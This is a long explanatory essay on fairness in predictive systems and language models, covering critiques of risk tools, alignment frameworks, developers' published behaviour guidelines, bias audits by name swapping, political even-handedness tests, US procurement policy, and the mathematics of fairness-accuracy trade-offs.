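Whether an agency should hire caseworkers before data scientists still depends on its costs. Screening another 1% of a country's jobseekers may cost far more than a small improvement to a model, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues leave agencies to supply their own figures. They also assume that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm, which is reasonable for career advice but not for fraud investigations. *V* counts the people found, and finding them is only useful if the office can offer them effective help.

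In 2012, Wisconsin launched a system that predicts which students are at risk of not graduating, partly to address racial gaps in achievement. Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated it in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), using nearly a decade of data. The system ranked students accurately by risk, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect on graduation. They also argued that the state could target help just as well by looking only at schools and districts, because so much of the students' risk came from their surroundings.

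### Systems that perhaps should not exist

Comparing groups or counting gains and losses may leave out what an institution owes to each person. Narayanan asks us to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS's errors. We would still have to ask whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not committed. The state may have an obligation to treat every defendant as a responsible person, and another to give them a real chance to challenge the evidence. Jailing black and white defendants at equal rates would not meet either obligation.

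Narayanan makes a similar complaint about software that scores job applicants from video interviews. Journalists found that one such tool, Retorio, scored the same video much higher when they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Even if such tools treat the sexes and races alike, Narayanan thinks they demean people by making them perform for a machine. Employers use them mostly for low-paid jobs such as retail and call-centre work. An auditor who compares groups within one hiring system won't notice that better-paid applicants never have to use it.

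Narayanan also describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants who pose such a risk. The argument for a single threshold is that courts should detain only people whose risk outweighs the harm of detention. If no existing tool can identify such people, that argument implies that courts should not use the tools to detain anyone.

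Narayanan, Angelina Wang and colleagues go further in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They examined eight consequential systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them. They found that the same objections applied to all eight, including poor accuracy, targets that don't match what people care about, and little opportunity to contest a decision. Redesigning the systems would not easily fix these problems, so they argue that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. The finding doesn't show that every system of this kind fails, because they chose the eight for their importance and not at random.

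In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus suggest some warning signs that an algorithm would "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". One is that a trait such as ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of data. Another is that people changed their behaviour in ways that defeated earlier attempts to remove a bias.

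Defenders of these tools can reply that without them, people would make the decisions, and might make them worse. This reply is stronger when someone has to choose. If a hospital has 100 places and 1,000 sick patients, a model trained on the right target may well help. The reply is weaker when the decision is avoidable, since nobody has to jail defendants for what they might do or score job applicants on their bookshelves. Critics often add that improving a bad system delays its replacement, although Narayanan concedes that this is hard to test.

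### Is equity the system's job?

Many people who care about inequality would still rather leave it to legislators. In 2016, Amazon chose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency. A black resident's chance of living in an eligible neighbourhood was less than half that of a white resident. Narayanan considers this unjust because it perpetuates old inequalities, but asks how much of the country's history Amazon has to put right and who should decide. He thinks democratic politics should settle this. Redistribution is broadly unpopular in the United States, and in his view some advocates have used technical definitions of fairness to avoid arguing for it in public.

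This objection applies more strongly to the lender than to the hospital. A hospital that runs a programme for people with complex health needs can start predicting those needs without a new law. Much the same is true of an employment office whose job is to help people at risk of long-term unemployment. But a bank that charges group A more so that it can charge group B less is redistributing money between customers who never voted for this, and discrimination law may forbid it.

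The weights are also open to dispute. Green admits that people disagree about which inequalities are unjust, and that his method can't settle the matter. Kasy's method requires someone to decide whose welfare counts, how to measure it and how much more a poor person's gain is worth than a rich person's. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in the abstract and discover what they value only by choosing between particular policies. If he is right, a committee will struggle to name the correct weight for group B without particular policies to choose between.

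However, a lender that maximises profit has also chosen weights, since it gives its borrowers' welfare a weight of zero except where that welfare affects repayment. People can often agree on a policy without agreeing on the weights. On the figures above, lending to people who score 30% harms them at any weight, and lending to people who score 60% helps them. Following Lindblom's argument, an analyst could work out the results for a range of weights and let people choose between the policies.

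The last worry is that making a system more equitable may make it less accurate, and the worse-off need accuracy too. A programme can't help a patient it fails to find. In the hospital study, though, changing the target from cost to chronic conditions improved accuracy about illness.

A hospital would give up accuracy in predicting costs. If the programme pays for itself by preventing expensive emergencies, choosing less expensive patients could shrink its budget, and some of the sickest people would lose their places. The target based on avoidable costs reduces that risk, but it selects fewer black patients than the target based on illness.

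## The view that ethics lies in how a general-purpose model behaves

A hospital that finds its tool has been predicting the wrong thing can choose a new target, but assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have no single target to replace. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn to predict what comes next in a text by training on an enormous body of writing. Developers then train the models further to answer questions and follow instructions.

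Suppose the invented lender starts using an assistant. A loan officer might ask it to summarise an application, a refused applicant might ask it what went wrong, and a manager might ask it to draft a policy on missed payments. These requests have no threshold and no recorded outcome like repayment, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate for them. Yet a summary that emphasises one missed payment and omits three years of regular rent payments could lead the officer to refuse an application, even though the assistant made no decision.

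People who work on these models therefore tend to judge them by how they behave. On this view, a model is ethically aligned if it tells the truth, treats people evenly and declines to help with serious harm, whatever task its users bring. One reason for judging models this way is that the same model may serve a bank, a school and a clinic. Most such organisations will never run their own fairness tests, and only the developer can improve the model's behaviour for all of them at once.

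### Aligned with what?

"Good behaviour" could mean obedience, helpfulness or something more demanding. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system might be aligned with. The right-hand column below applies each to a hypothetical applicant who asks the lender's assistant for the biggest loan available.

| Aligned with | The system does what ... | What the assistant might do |
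|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person tells it to do | Name the biggest loan on the price list |
| Intentions | the person means | Find the biggest loan this applicant could get |
| Revealed preferences | the person's past behaviour suggests they prefer | Offer a fourth short-term loan, because they took three before |
| Ideal preferences | the person would want if informed and rational | Suggest a smaller loan that costs less overall |
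| Interests | is good for the person | Send them to a free debt adviser |
| Values | is morally right, as the person or society sees it | Also consider the relative who would have to guarantee the loan |

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and that researchers have mostly pictured a single person giving the orders. *Position* (2024), a survey of research on alignment between humans and AI, adds that people prefer some things that harm them, have preferences about how other people live, and adapt their preferences to what they think they can get. For example, someone in group B who has always been refused credit may have stopped wanting a mortgage, and an assistant that learned from their behaviour would never mention one.

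Ideal preferences and interests avoid those problems but risk paternalism, since somebody has to decide what the applicant would want on reflection. Gabriel prefers an approach based on principles, which combines the different goals systematically. He thinks developers need principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, and that this doesn't require discovering the true morality first.

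He explores three ways to find such principles. One is to look for values that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights. Another is to use the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance to work out what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. The last is to combine people's actual views, by voting or another method of social choice.

The lending example shows how much each approach could settle. Most traditions would condemn an assistant that insulted members of group B, but they have no shared view on whether it should recommend a lower threshold for them. People behind the veil wouldn't know which group they belonged to, so they would probably care about good borrowers in both, though they could still disagree about how much risk to accept. A vote would produce an answer, but it might be a bad one if group B were a small minority. Gabriel's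 argument is strongest as a reason why a company shouldn't settle these questions by itself, and less useful to an engineer who has to train a model on a short deadline.

### Serving people who disagree

Some researchers want models to reflect disagreement instead of settling it, an approach they call pluralistic alignment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with training every model on a "Silicon Valley default" set of preferences. Millions of people with different religions and politics use the same few models. If those models all favor the same side of a contested question, they could narrow public debate in a way no newspaper could.

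*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. Suppose 70% of people think a lender should ignore the debts of an applicant's parents, and 30% think it should count them. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the "Overton window" (the range of views a society treats as acceptable), sets out every reasonable answer. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user or deployer picks. A distributional model matches the population, so it recommends ignoring the debts in about 70% of conversations and counting them in the rest.

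Distributional pluralism could be useful for simulating a survey, but if a lender used it to assess applicants, three in ten might have their parents' debts held against them by chance. Steerable pluralism lets the lender choose how the model answers, which is fine when the choice concerns tone but less so when it concerns prejudice. Overton pluralism leaves the choice to the reader, but someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and people who disagree about the question will often disagree about that too.

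The kinds can also conflict. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared versions of Meta's Llama 2 with and without alignment training, collecting five answers from each version to yes-or-no questions on which sources disagree. Before alignment training, the model mostly picked yes or no. Afterward, it gave both sides much more often, but its five answers to each question were also more alike, so different readers would see much the same thing.

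Llama 2 is an old model, and *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that few papers have tried to match the distribution of a model's answers to a population's values. One prominent attempt combined several smaller models, each representing a community such as Democrats or Republicans, and weighted each model by its community's size. This works only if each model represents its community well, which is hard to check. The 2026 paper instead uses survey-style data on people's values for each question.

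### Two written accounts of good behaviour

Developers have had to choose how their models should behave, and two have published long documents describing their choices. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe in *Claude's Constitution* as playing a crucial role in training.

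| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | None of the five values is named after it, but "care" includes attending to the circumstances of those affected | One of many values to weigh; Claude should also refuse to help a business discriminate illegally against its users |
| Honesty | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about | Be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", without even white lies |
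| Even-handedness | Approach questions objectively, but take a side when asked | Give balanced information on contested questions, without "false balance" where the evidence is clear |

The OpenAI column draws on two news reports, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had linked fairness to publishing the rules, on the grounds that users can't challenge unfair treatment until they know "how and why AI is treating them the way it is". This is a demand for transparency, and meeting it wouldn't determine how the lender should treat group B.

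In Gabriel's terms, OpenAI aims somewhere between intentions and ideal preferences. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who is about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user might regret it, but must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their decision. OpenAI also has a reason for not aiming at values. It wrote in March that training models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of the social good would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

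Anthropic's approach is closer to one based on values. The company says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", and it holds the model to a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold each other. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the company's reasoning that Claude's position and influence in society "make honesty even more crucial". Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks OpenAI's October rewrite widened the difference. OpenAI dropped sections that had asked its model to love humanity and be curious, and described the cuts as retiring style guidance.

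Rules are easier to test than character. A tester can check whether a model takes a side when nobody asked it to, but there is no set of correct answers for testing whether it is wise. OpenAI's rules also have levels of authority. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and OpenAI has promised never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. But the two documents differ only in degree. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar finds that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles without clear-cut rules, but credits it with ranked priorities, hard constraints and worked examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they reveal little about hard cases.

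Neither document proves anything about how a model behaves. OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, because training lags behind the text, can't cover every situation, and sometimes teaches the right answer for the wrong reason. In March it released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios meant to test as many of the Spec's claims as possible, with a few examples for each. Newer models comply more often, though OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by rules written after they were built.

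Outsiders have run similar checks. *SpecEval* (2025) takes statements from a developer's published rules, generates prompts to test each one, and has AI models judge whether the answers comply. Across 16 models, it found compliance gaps of up to 20% between developers. It also checked whether a developer's own model judges that developer's answers to follow its rules. If it doesn't, the developer needs to fix either the model's behavior or an unclear rule.

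### Changing only the name

Testing for bias between groups needs something more specific. The usual method adapts an old experiment in which researchers sent employers identical applications under different names:

1. Write a realistic prompt, such as a loan application or a CV with a job description.
2. Make copies that differ only in a name, or in a stated race, sex or age.
3. Ask the model for the same recommendation on every copy, and repeat each request, because a model can give different answers to identical prompts.
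4. Compare the recommendations within each pair.

Suppose the lender runs this test on 1,000 files, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The assistant recommends approval under both names in 450 cases, under only the A name in 30, and under only the B name in 10. The recommendation therefore changed with the name for 40 applicants, even though the approval rates of 48% and 46% give an impact ratio of 0.96, which looks harmless. Most of these changes are noise if recommendations change just as often when the lender runs each file twice with the same name. If those repeat runs hardly ever differ, the A name helped some applicants and the B name helped others.

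*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), by Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, applied the method to 70 kinds of decision, including loans, visas and jobs. Claude 2 tended to favour women and non-white people over otherwise identical white men, and to disfavour people over 60. The effects were generally smaller when only a name suggested race and sex. Adding a sentence to the prompt, such as a statement that discrimination is illegal, greatly reduced the gaps.

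A year later, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found the opposite pattern for race. They tested models that score how closely a CV matches a job advert, and the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests. Both findings can be true, since the systems did different jobs and had different training. The direction of bias varies between systems, so nobody can correct for "AI bias" in general.

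A model may also seem fair in a simple test but show bias in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added ordinary details to hiring prompts, such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and an instruction to be selective. Models that had seemed unbiased then showed gaps in interview rates of up to 12%, in favour of black candidates over white ones and women over men. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably help. Editing the parts of a model's internal activity that represent race and sex usually brought the gap below 1%.

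Newer models have largely replaced the ones these results describe, and audits of language models go out of date quickly. The results are more useful as evidence that employers have to test an assistant with their own prompts to know how it treats candidates.

A name swap detects whether the name itself makes a difference, but not the effect of anything else in the file that differs between groups. The lender's original scoring model doesn't use names, so it would get a perfect result while still approving 56% of group A and 38% of group B. The redlining lender would also pass, since it uses only addresses.

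### Testing political even-handedness

Swapping can also test whether a model treats political opinions evenly. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. One prompt in a pair might ask why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better, and the other why the Republican approach is. A second model checks whether one answer is longer, better argued or more hedged than the other. By this measure Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, so differences of a point or two near the top mean little, but Llama 4 is too far behind for the choice of grader to explain the gap.

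OpenAI had published a different test the month before. The test had about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grader looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. They did well on neutral questions but worse on emotional ones, and charged liberal wording biased them more than charged conservative wording.

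The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political answers showed signs of bias.

The tests also measure different virtues. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for a true claim and a false one would score very well on Anthropic's paired prompts. Such equal treatment is reasonable when the user asked for an essay and the question is about values, like how much to tax the rich, but it is worse when someone asks whether a vaccine works. Both companies tell their models, in their documents, to be objective about facts, so an even-handedness score needs to be paired with a test of accuracy.

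### When treating groups alike is the mistake

Name swaps and paired prompts reward a model for giving matching answers, but matching answers are sometimes wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies to men and not to women. A model that claims otherwise in the name of fairness is wrong about the law.

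The researchers built a test with 16,000 questions in eight scenarios. Some questions call for a distinction between groups and others don't, so a model can't do well by always drawing a distinction or never drawing one. One score measures how often a model draws a distinction when it should, and another measures how often the distinctions it draws are warranted.

The questions are either descriptive, depending on facts such as who is subject to the draft, or normative, depending on values, such as whether it does more harm to call a Muslim a terrorist than to call a girl one. Wang and colleagues separate both kinds from tests of correlation, which look for associations such as linking a job with one sex. After testing ten models, they concluded that difference awareness is a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire. This makes sense if those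 methods teach a model that treating everybody the same is always the safe answer.

A model might fail because it lacks knowledge of the relevant difference, or because it has that knowledge but defaults to equal treatment. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues for the second explanation. Its method first prompts a model to identify which differences between the groups matter in the situation, then to decide what to do about them. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this two-step method outperformed prompting for the decision directly, even when the researchers simulated a leak of the test questions to give the direct method an advantage.

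That is fairly good evidence that the knowledge is often there. Ordinary users ask in one step, though, so they may still have the problem. A prompt that tells a model to look for differences might also lead it to find some that don't matter, which is why the questions where equal treatment is correct are important.

A more basic objection to the normative half of the test is that people who think everyone should get the same answer regardless of group will reject the answer key for some questions without making a factual error. Unlike the descriptive questions, which test knowledge of the law, the normative questions measure how closely a model's answers match the views of whoever wrote the key.

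### The US order on "woke AI"

The same dispute reached US government policy on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, language models that federal agencies buy must be truth-seeking, which includes being historically accurate and acknowledging uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

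The order's case begins with real failures. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of America's founders and of Second World War German soldiers as people of several races, because Google had tuned it to show diverse people without making exceptions for historical subjects. Google apologised and paused the feature. The order cites an example of this kind as proof that developers had put representation ahead of truth. The images were also wrong by Wang and colleagues' standard, because they ignored a difference that mattered. Supporters add that the government is only acting as a customer and need not pay for a model that misinforms its staff. The order itself advises restraint in regulating what companies sell to everyone else.

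Critics answer that the order isn't neutral, because it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma and counts concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as part of that dogma. Suppose a federal housing official asks an assistant why group B repays less often. If lenders did refuse mortgages to the parents of people in group B, the truthful answer includes that history, but a cautious supplier might train its model to leave it out. Free-speech advocates also worry that a company that sells one model to everybody may adjust it for everybody to keep a federal contract, even though the order applies only to government purchases. Many researchers doubt that a model without any slant is possible, since someone has to choose the training data and write the guidelines.

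Supporters can reply to the last point that the order forbids only deliberate slant, and that a supplier can satisfy much of it by disclosing its instructions and test results. The procurement guidance also tends to favor disclosure. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put both principles into their contracts for language models, and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Under the guidance, agencies ask suppliers for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and limits, and a way for users to report bad answers, but there is no pass mark for any test. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause that would apply the principles to its AI suppliers.

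Without a pass mark, officials don't have to judge every contested fact, but suppliers have to guess what would count as a breach and will probably pay most attention to the concepts the order names. The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, since neither defends the Gemini images. They disagree about whether the history behind a gap between groups is part of the truth or a political reading of it, which a test of even-handedness can't settle.

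### A well-behaved model in an unfair system

The main objection to judging models by their conduct is that a well-behaved model can still be part of an unfair system. Suppose the lender's assistant is honest, passes every name swap and gives a balanced account of the history of mortgage lending. The lender then uses it to write kind, accurate letters to the 264 good borrowers in group B whom it refuses at the 80% threshold. Those borrowers still have no loans, even though the assistant has done nothing wrong. OpenAI concedes the general point when it writes that the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product".

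Someone who holds this view can reply that good conduct is meant to supplement the other tests by setting a minimum standard for thousands of deployers, many of whom nobody will audit. A well-behaved model can also object to an instruction, which a scoring formula can't do. If the manager asks it to draft a rule that rejects everyone in the south of the city, it can point out that the rule will mostly affect group B and may be illegal. Under Anthropic's constitution, it should refuse to help with illegal discrimination.

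How useful this is depends on what the model can see. OpenAI notes that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what happens to its answers. If a loan officer pastes in one application at a time, the model cannot notice a pattern across 2,000 of them. And if the manager hears the warning but still adopts a harsh but lawful rule, OpenAI's Spec would generally have the model respect that choice, because otherwise it would be overruling the people who answer for the decision.

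## Can a system be accurate, fair and equitable at once?

However well the assistant behaves, the manager still has to approve a lending rule that somebody will object to. People want accurate predictions, approvals that are equally reliable in both groups, the same chance of a loan for good borrowers in either group, and loans that leave people better off. Some of these goals conflict mathematically, while others conflict only because the lender is short of data or money.

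### Where the conflict comes from

Suppose a group has *n* members and a base rate of *p*. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. The lender correctly approves *np*(1 − FNR) people. For each correct approval it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong approvals by the *n*(1 − *p*) people who would default gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

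In group A, the false positive rate, or the share of defaulters who get a loan, is 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8, or 20%. Suppose the lender's critics want approvals in group B to be as reliable as those in group A, at 85.7% instead of 63.2%, while the lender still approves 80% of good borrowers. In group B, *p*/(1 − *p*) is only 3/7, so the false positive rate has to fall from 20% to 5.7%. Defaulters in group A would then be three and a half times as likely to get a loan as defaulters in group B. A better algorithm can't avoid this, because the formula doesn't depend on how the lender makes its decisions.

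The lender can't reach that 5.7% with its current scores. It could make approvals in group B 85.7% reliable by approving only about 47 people, but it would then refuse 87% of the group's good borrowers.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to explain the dispute over COMPAS. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. If the tool's predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants had matched those for black defendants, its false positive rate would still have been about 27% for white defendants and 45% for black defendants. Most of the gap ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in rearrest rates, if the ratings must be equally reliable for both groups.

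### The same conflict in scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't have it.

The proof is short. Let *y* be the average score of people who would repay and *x* the average score of people who would default. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

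(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

For group A this is 0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.6, and for group B it is 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 0.3. If *x* and *y* have to be the same in both groups, the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. The lender would have to give every defaulter a score of 0% and every good borrower 100%, which is perfect prediction.

The other exception is equal base rates, where the two equations become one, which has many solutions. For instance, the lender could give everybody the same score. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. The rooms in Hedden's coin example had equal base rates, and their error rates still differed.

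Calibrated scores can have equal error rates across groups, although people often summarise these results as saying they can't. The invented lender's scores are calibrated, and its error rates are equal at a 50% threshold. This is consistent with both theorems, because good borrowers' scores average 76% in group A and 58% in group B, which breaks one of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, and the predictive values differ, as Chouldechova's formula requires.

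The lender example also shows that error rates can be equal without any loss of accuracy. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, 50% is already the best threshold. The theorems show that certain measures can't all be exactly equal across groups, but they don't show that every improvement on one measure makes another worse, or that a fairer system is always less accurate.

### How much has to give?

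Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, put a size on the conflict. For yes-or-no decisions, take the gap between the groups' selection rates and add the larger of two other gaps, in approval rates among good borrowers and among defaulters. The total must be at least

(gap in base rates) × (share of good borrowers approved − share of defaulters approved)

The last bracket measures how well the decisions separate good borrowers from defaulters in either group. For the lender it is 80% − 20%, or 60 points. The base rates are 30 points apart, so the total must be at least 60% of 30, or 18 points. The lender's total is exactly 18, all from the gap in selection rates. If the lender equalised selection rates but still separated borrowers as well as it does now in either group, a gap of at least 18 points would appear in the error rates. If the base rates were 60% and 57%, the minimum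 would be under two points, which few people would notice.

Smola and Smola compared this limit with real methods on three datasets: COMPAS, a set of California incomes, and Adult, which records whether Americans earn over $50,000. Methods that try to remove group information from the data before training mostly fell well short of the limit, losing more predictive power than fairness mathematically requires. Much of the loss that seemed to come from fairness therefore came from poor methods.

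In all 30 tests, making error rates exactly equal did not make predictions worse for the group that was harder to predict. It made them worse for the group that was easier to predict. This is somewhat reassuring for people who worry about disadvantaged groups, but it achieves equality by levelling down.

They also prove that no finite list of group comparisons can certify that a system is fair, because whenever the groups' data differ, some further comparison will come out unequal, even if base rates are the same. This is a very high standard, since it requires every conceivable comparison to match, and no auditor needs that. Someone who believes in using a single threshold for both groups would not call a lender unfair merely because incomes differ between groups A and B.

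### Nearly equal

Few regulators would object to false positive rates of 20% for one group and 21% for another. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if their three conditions nearly hold, base rates must be nearly equal or predictions nearly perfect, but "nearly" covers a wide range. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tested whether false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values could all be close across groups. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they found many solutions when base rates differed by 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by 20.

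They then looked for such solutions in five real datasets, with 32 combinations of an outcome and a trait such as sex or race. In 29 of them, at least one size of selection met all three conditions without reducing the selection's predictive value. For US commuting times, they found solutions even though racial groups' base rates differed by up to 21 points. For a German exam in Ukraine, where urban and rural pupils' base rates differed by 18 points, they found none. The exam outcome was rare, which seems to make the conflict worse.

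However, Bell and colleagues already knew the outcomes when they searched. Someone who knew who would repay could do the same for the lender by approving 480 good borrowers and 36 defaulters in group A, and 240 good borrowers and 32 defaulters in group B. All three measures would then differ by no more than five points between the groups, and the decisions would be more accurate than the lender's. But the lender doesn't know who will repay, and it can't identify those 240 people from its scores. The study shows that such selections are possible under the theorem, but not how to find a model that makes them.

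A tolerance can also be too easy to meet. The lender that levelled down, approving only 80 people in group A and 40 in group B, would pass because it lends to so few people that the groups' results are nearly equal. Good borrowers in both groups have the same chance of approval, 90% of approved applicants in each group repay, and the false positive rates are 2% and 0.6%.

### What fairness has cost in practice

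*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) is an early and influential study of actual models. It covers four problems in which an agency can help only some of the people who need it. In Johnson County, Kansas, a model chose 500 people for mental health outreach from those at risk of returning to jail. The other three problems involved housing inspections in San Jose, school dropouts in El Salvador and requests for classroom funding in the United States.

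Before any correction, the models found a much larger share of the people in need in some groups than in others. In Kansas, for example, the share was about 50% higher for white people. The researchers then gave each group its own cutoff, so that the programme would reach the same share of people in need in every group without using more places. When they tested the cutoffs on later data, the share of places that went to people who needed them changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems.

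They suggest that scarce places help explain why this reduced accuracy so little. When an agency takes only the highest-scoring people, many just below the cutoff may be almost as likely to need help, so swapping a few barely lowers accuracy. They add that the loss should be greater where a model predicts much less well for one group.

The invented lender with an 80% threshold is such a case. Suppose it can fund only the 520 loans it makes at that threshold, and wants good borrowers in both groups to have the same chance of getting one. The remedy is the same as in Kansas, but nobody in group B scores between 60% and 90%, so the lender must move about 171 loans from people in group A who score 90% to people in group B who score 60%. The share of its loans that get repaid then drops from 90% to 80%.

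More recent studies disagree about how much accuracy is lost when a system is made fairer. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adjusted models' decisions to bring selection rates closer together and found a measurable loss of accuracy on five datasets.

| Data | Model | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| FairGround | Random forest | 1.0 |
| | Logistic regression | 14.8 |
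| | Gradient boosting | 15.9 |
| MEPS (US medical spending) | All models tested | 7.1 to 13.3 |
| Student performance | Random forest and gradient boosting | 7.6 |
| COMPAS and Folktables (US census data) | All models tested | 3.5 or less |

All three FairGround models closed 96% to 97% of the gap in selection rates, but one lost only a fifteenth as much accuracy as the others. On the student data, the random forest lost accuracy and the gap widened. These figures also include the effect of changing the goal of the decisions, so making the decisions fairer does not account for all of the lost accuracy.

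*FAIRPLAI* (2025) found smaller losses in accuracy, which changed by at most six points on five datasets. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found that accuracy held fairly steady under modest fairness requirements and dropped visibly under strict ones. We would expect this if a developer starts with the changes that improve fairness with little loss of accuracy.

*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports the most discouraging result. On the COMPAS dataset, small improvements in fairness often required accuracy to fall by nearly a third, although some solutions narrowed the gap in selection rates by up to 33% with almost no loss of accuracy. On the Adult dataset, halving the disparity reduced accuracy by only 2%.

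Fairness alone can't explain the loss of a third of a system's accuracy. On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS predicts correctly for 65% of black and white defendants, so losing a third of that accuracy would leave it right about 43% of the time. A rule that rates everyone low risk treats the groups identically and is right 53% of the time, so a method that does worse is itself at fault.

How much accuracy a developer loses by making a system fairer also depends on what they were using before. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested a model trained to make predictions from many different tables of data, with a penalty for unfairness. The model narrowed the gaps between groups by 32% to 36%, but it was 5.3% less accurate than the best model of the same type and 2% less accurate than XGBoost, a standard method. It was both fairer and slightly more accurate than logistic regression,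 a simpler method. A bank that still uses logistic regression could therefore improve on both counts by switching, even though a developer starting from the best available model would face a trade-off.

In these studies, modest improvements in fairness often reduce accuracy by a few points or less, but complete equality sometimes reduces it a lot. Because the loss varies, developers have to measure it on their own data, with more than one method.

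### Equally accurate models

A system can sometimes be made fairer without losing accuracy, because equally accurate models can make their mistakes about different people. Suppose the lender can buy either rent records or overdraft records, and each would let it approve 50 more good borrowers. With rent records, 10 of them would be in group A and 40 in group B, and with overdraft records those numbers would be reversed. Either purchase would raise accuracy from 80% to 82.5%, so a lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer one over the other. But the impact ratio would be 0.74 with rent records and 0.65 with overdraft records.

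Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as which sample of records to use or which random number to start from. Two runs on the same dataset can therefore produce equally accurate models that reject different applicants.

In a US disparate impact case, a person who was refused a loan can show that the lender's model approves groups at different rates, and the lender can answer that the model serves a business need. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the need equally well. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines how anyone would find such an alternative.

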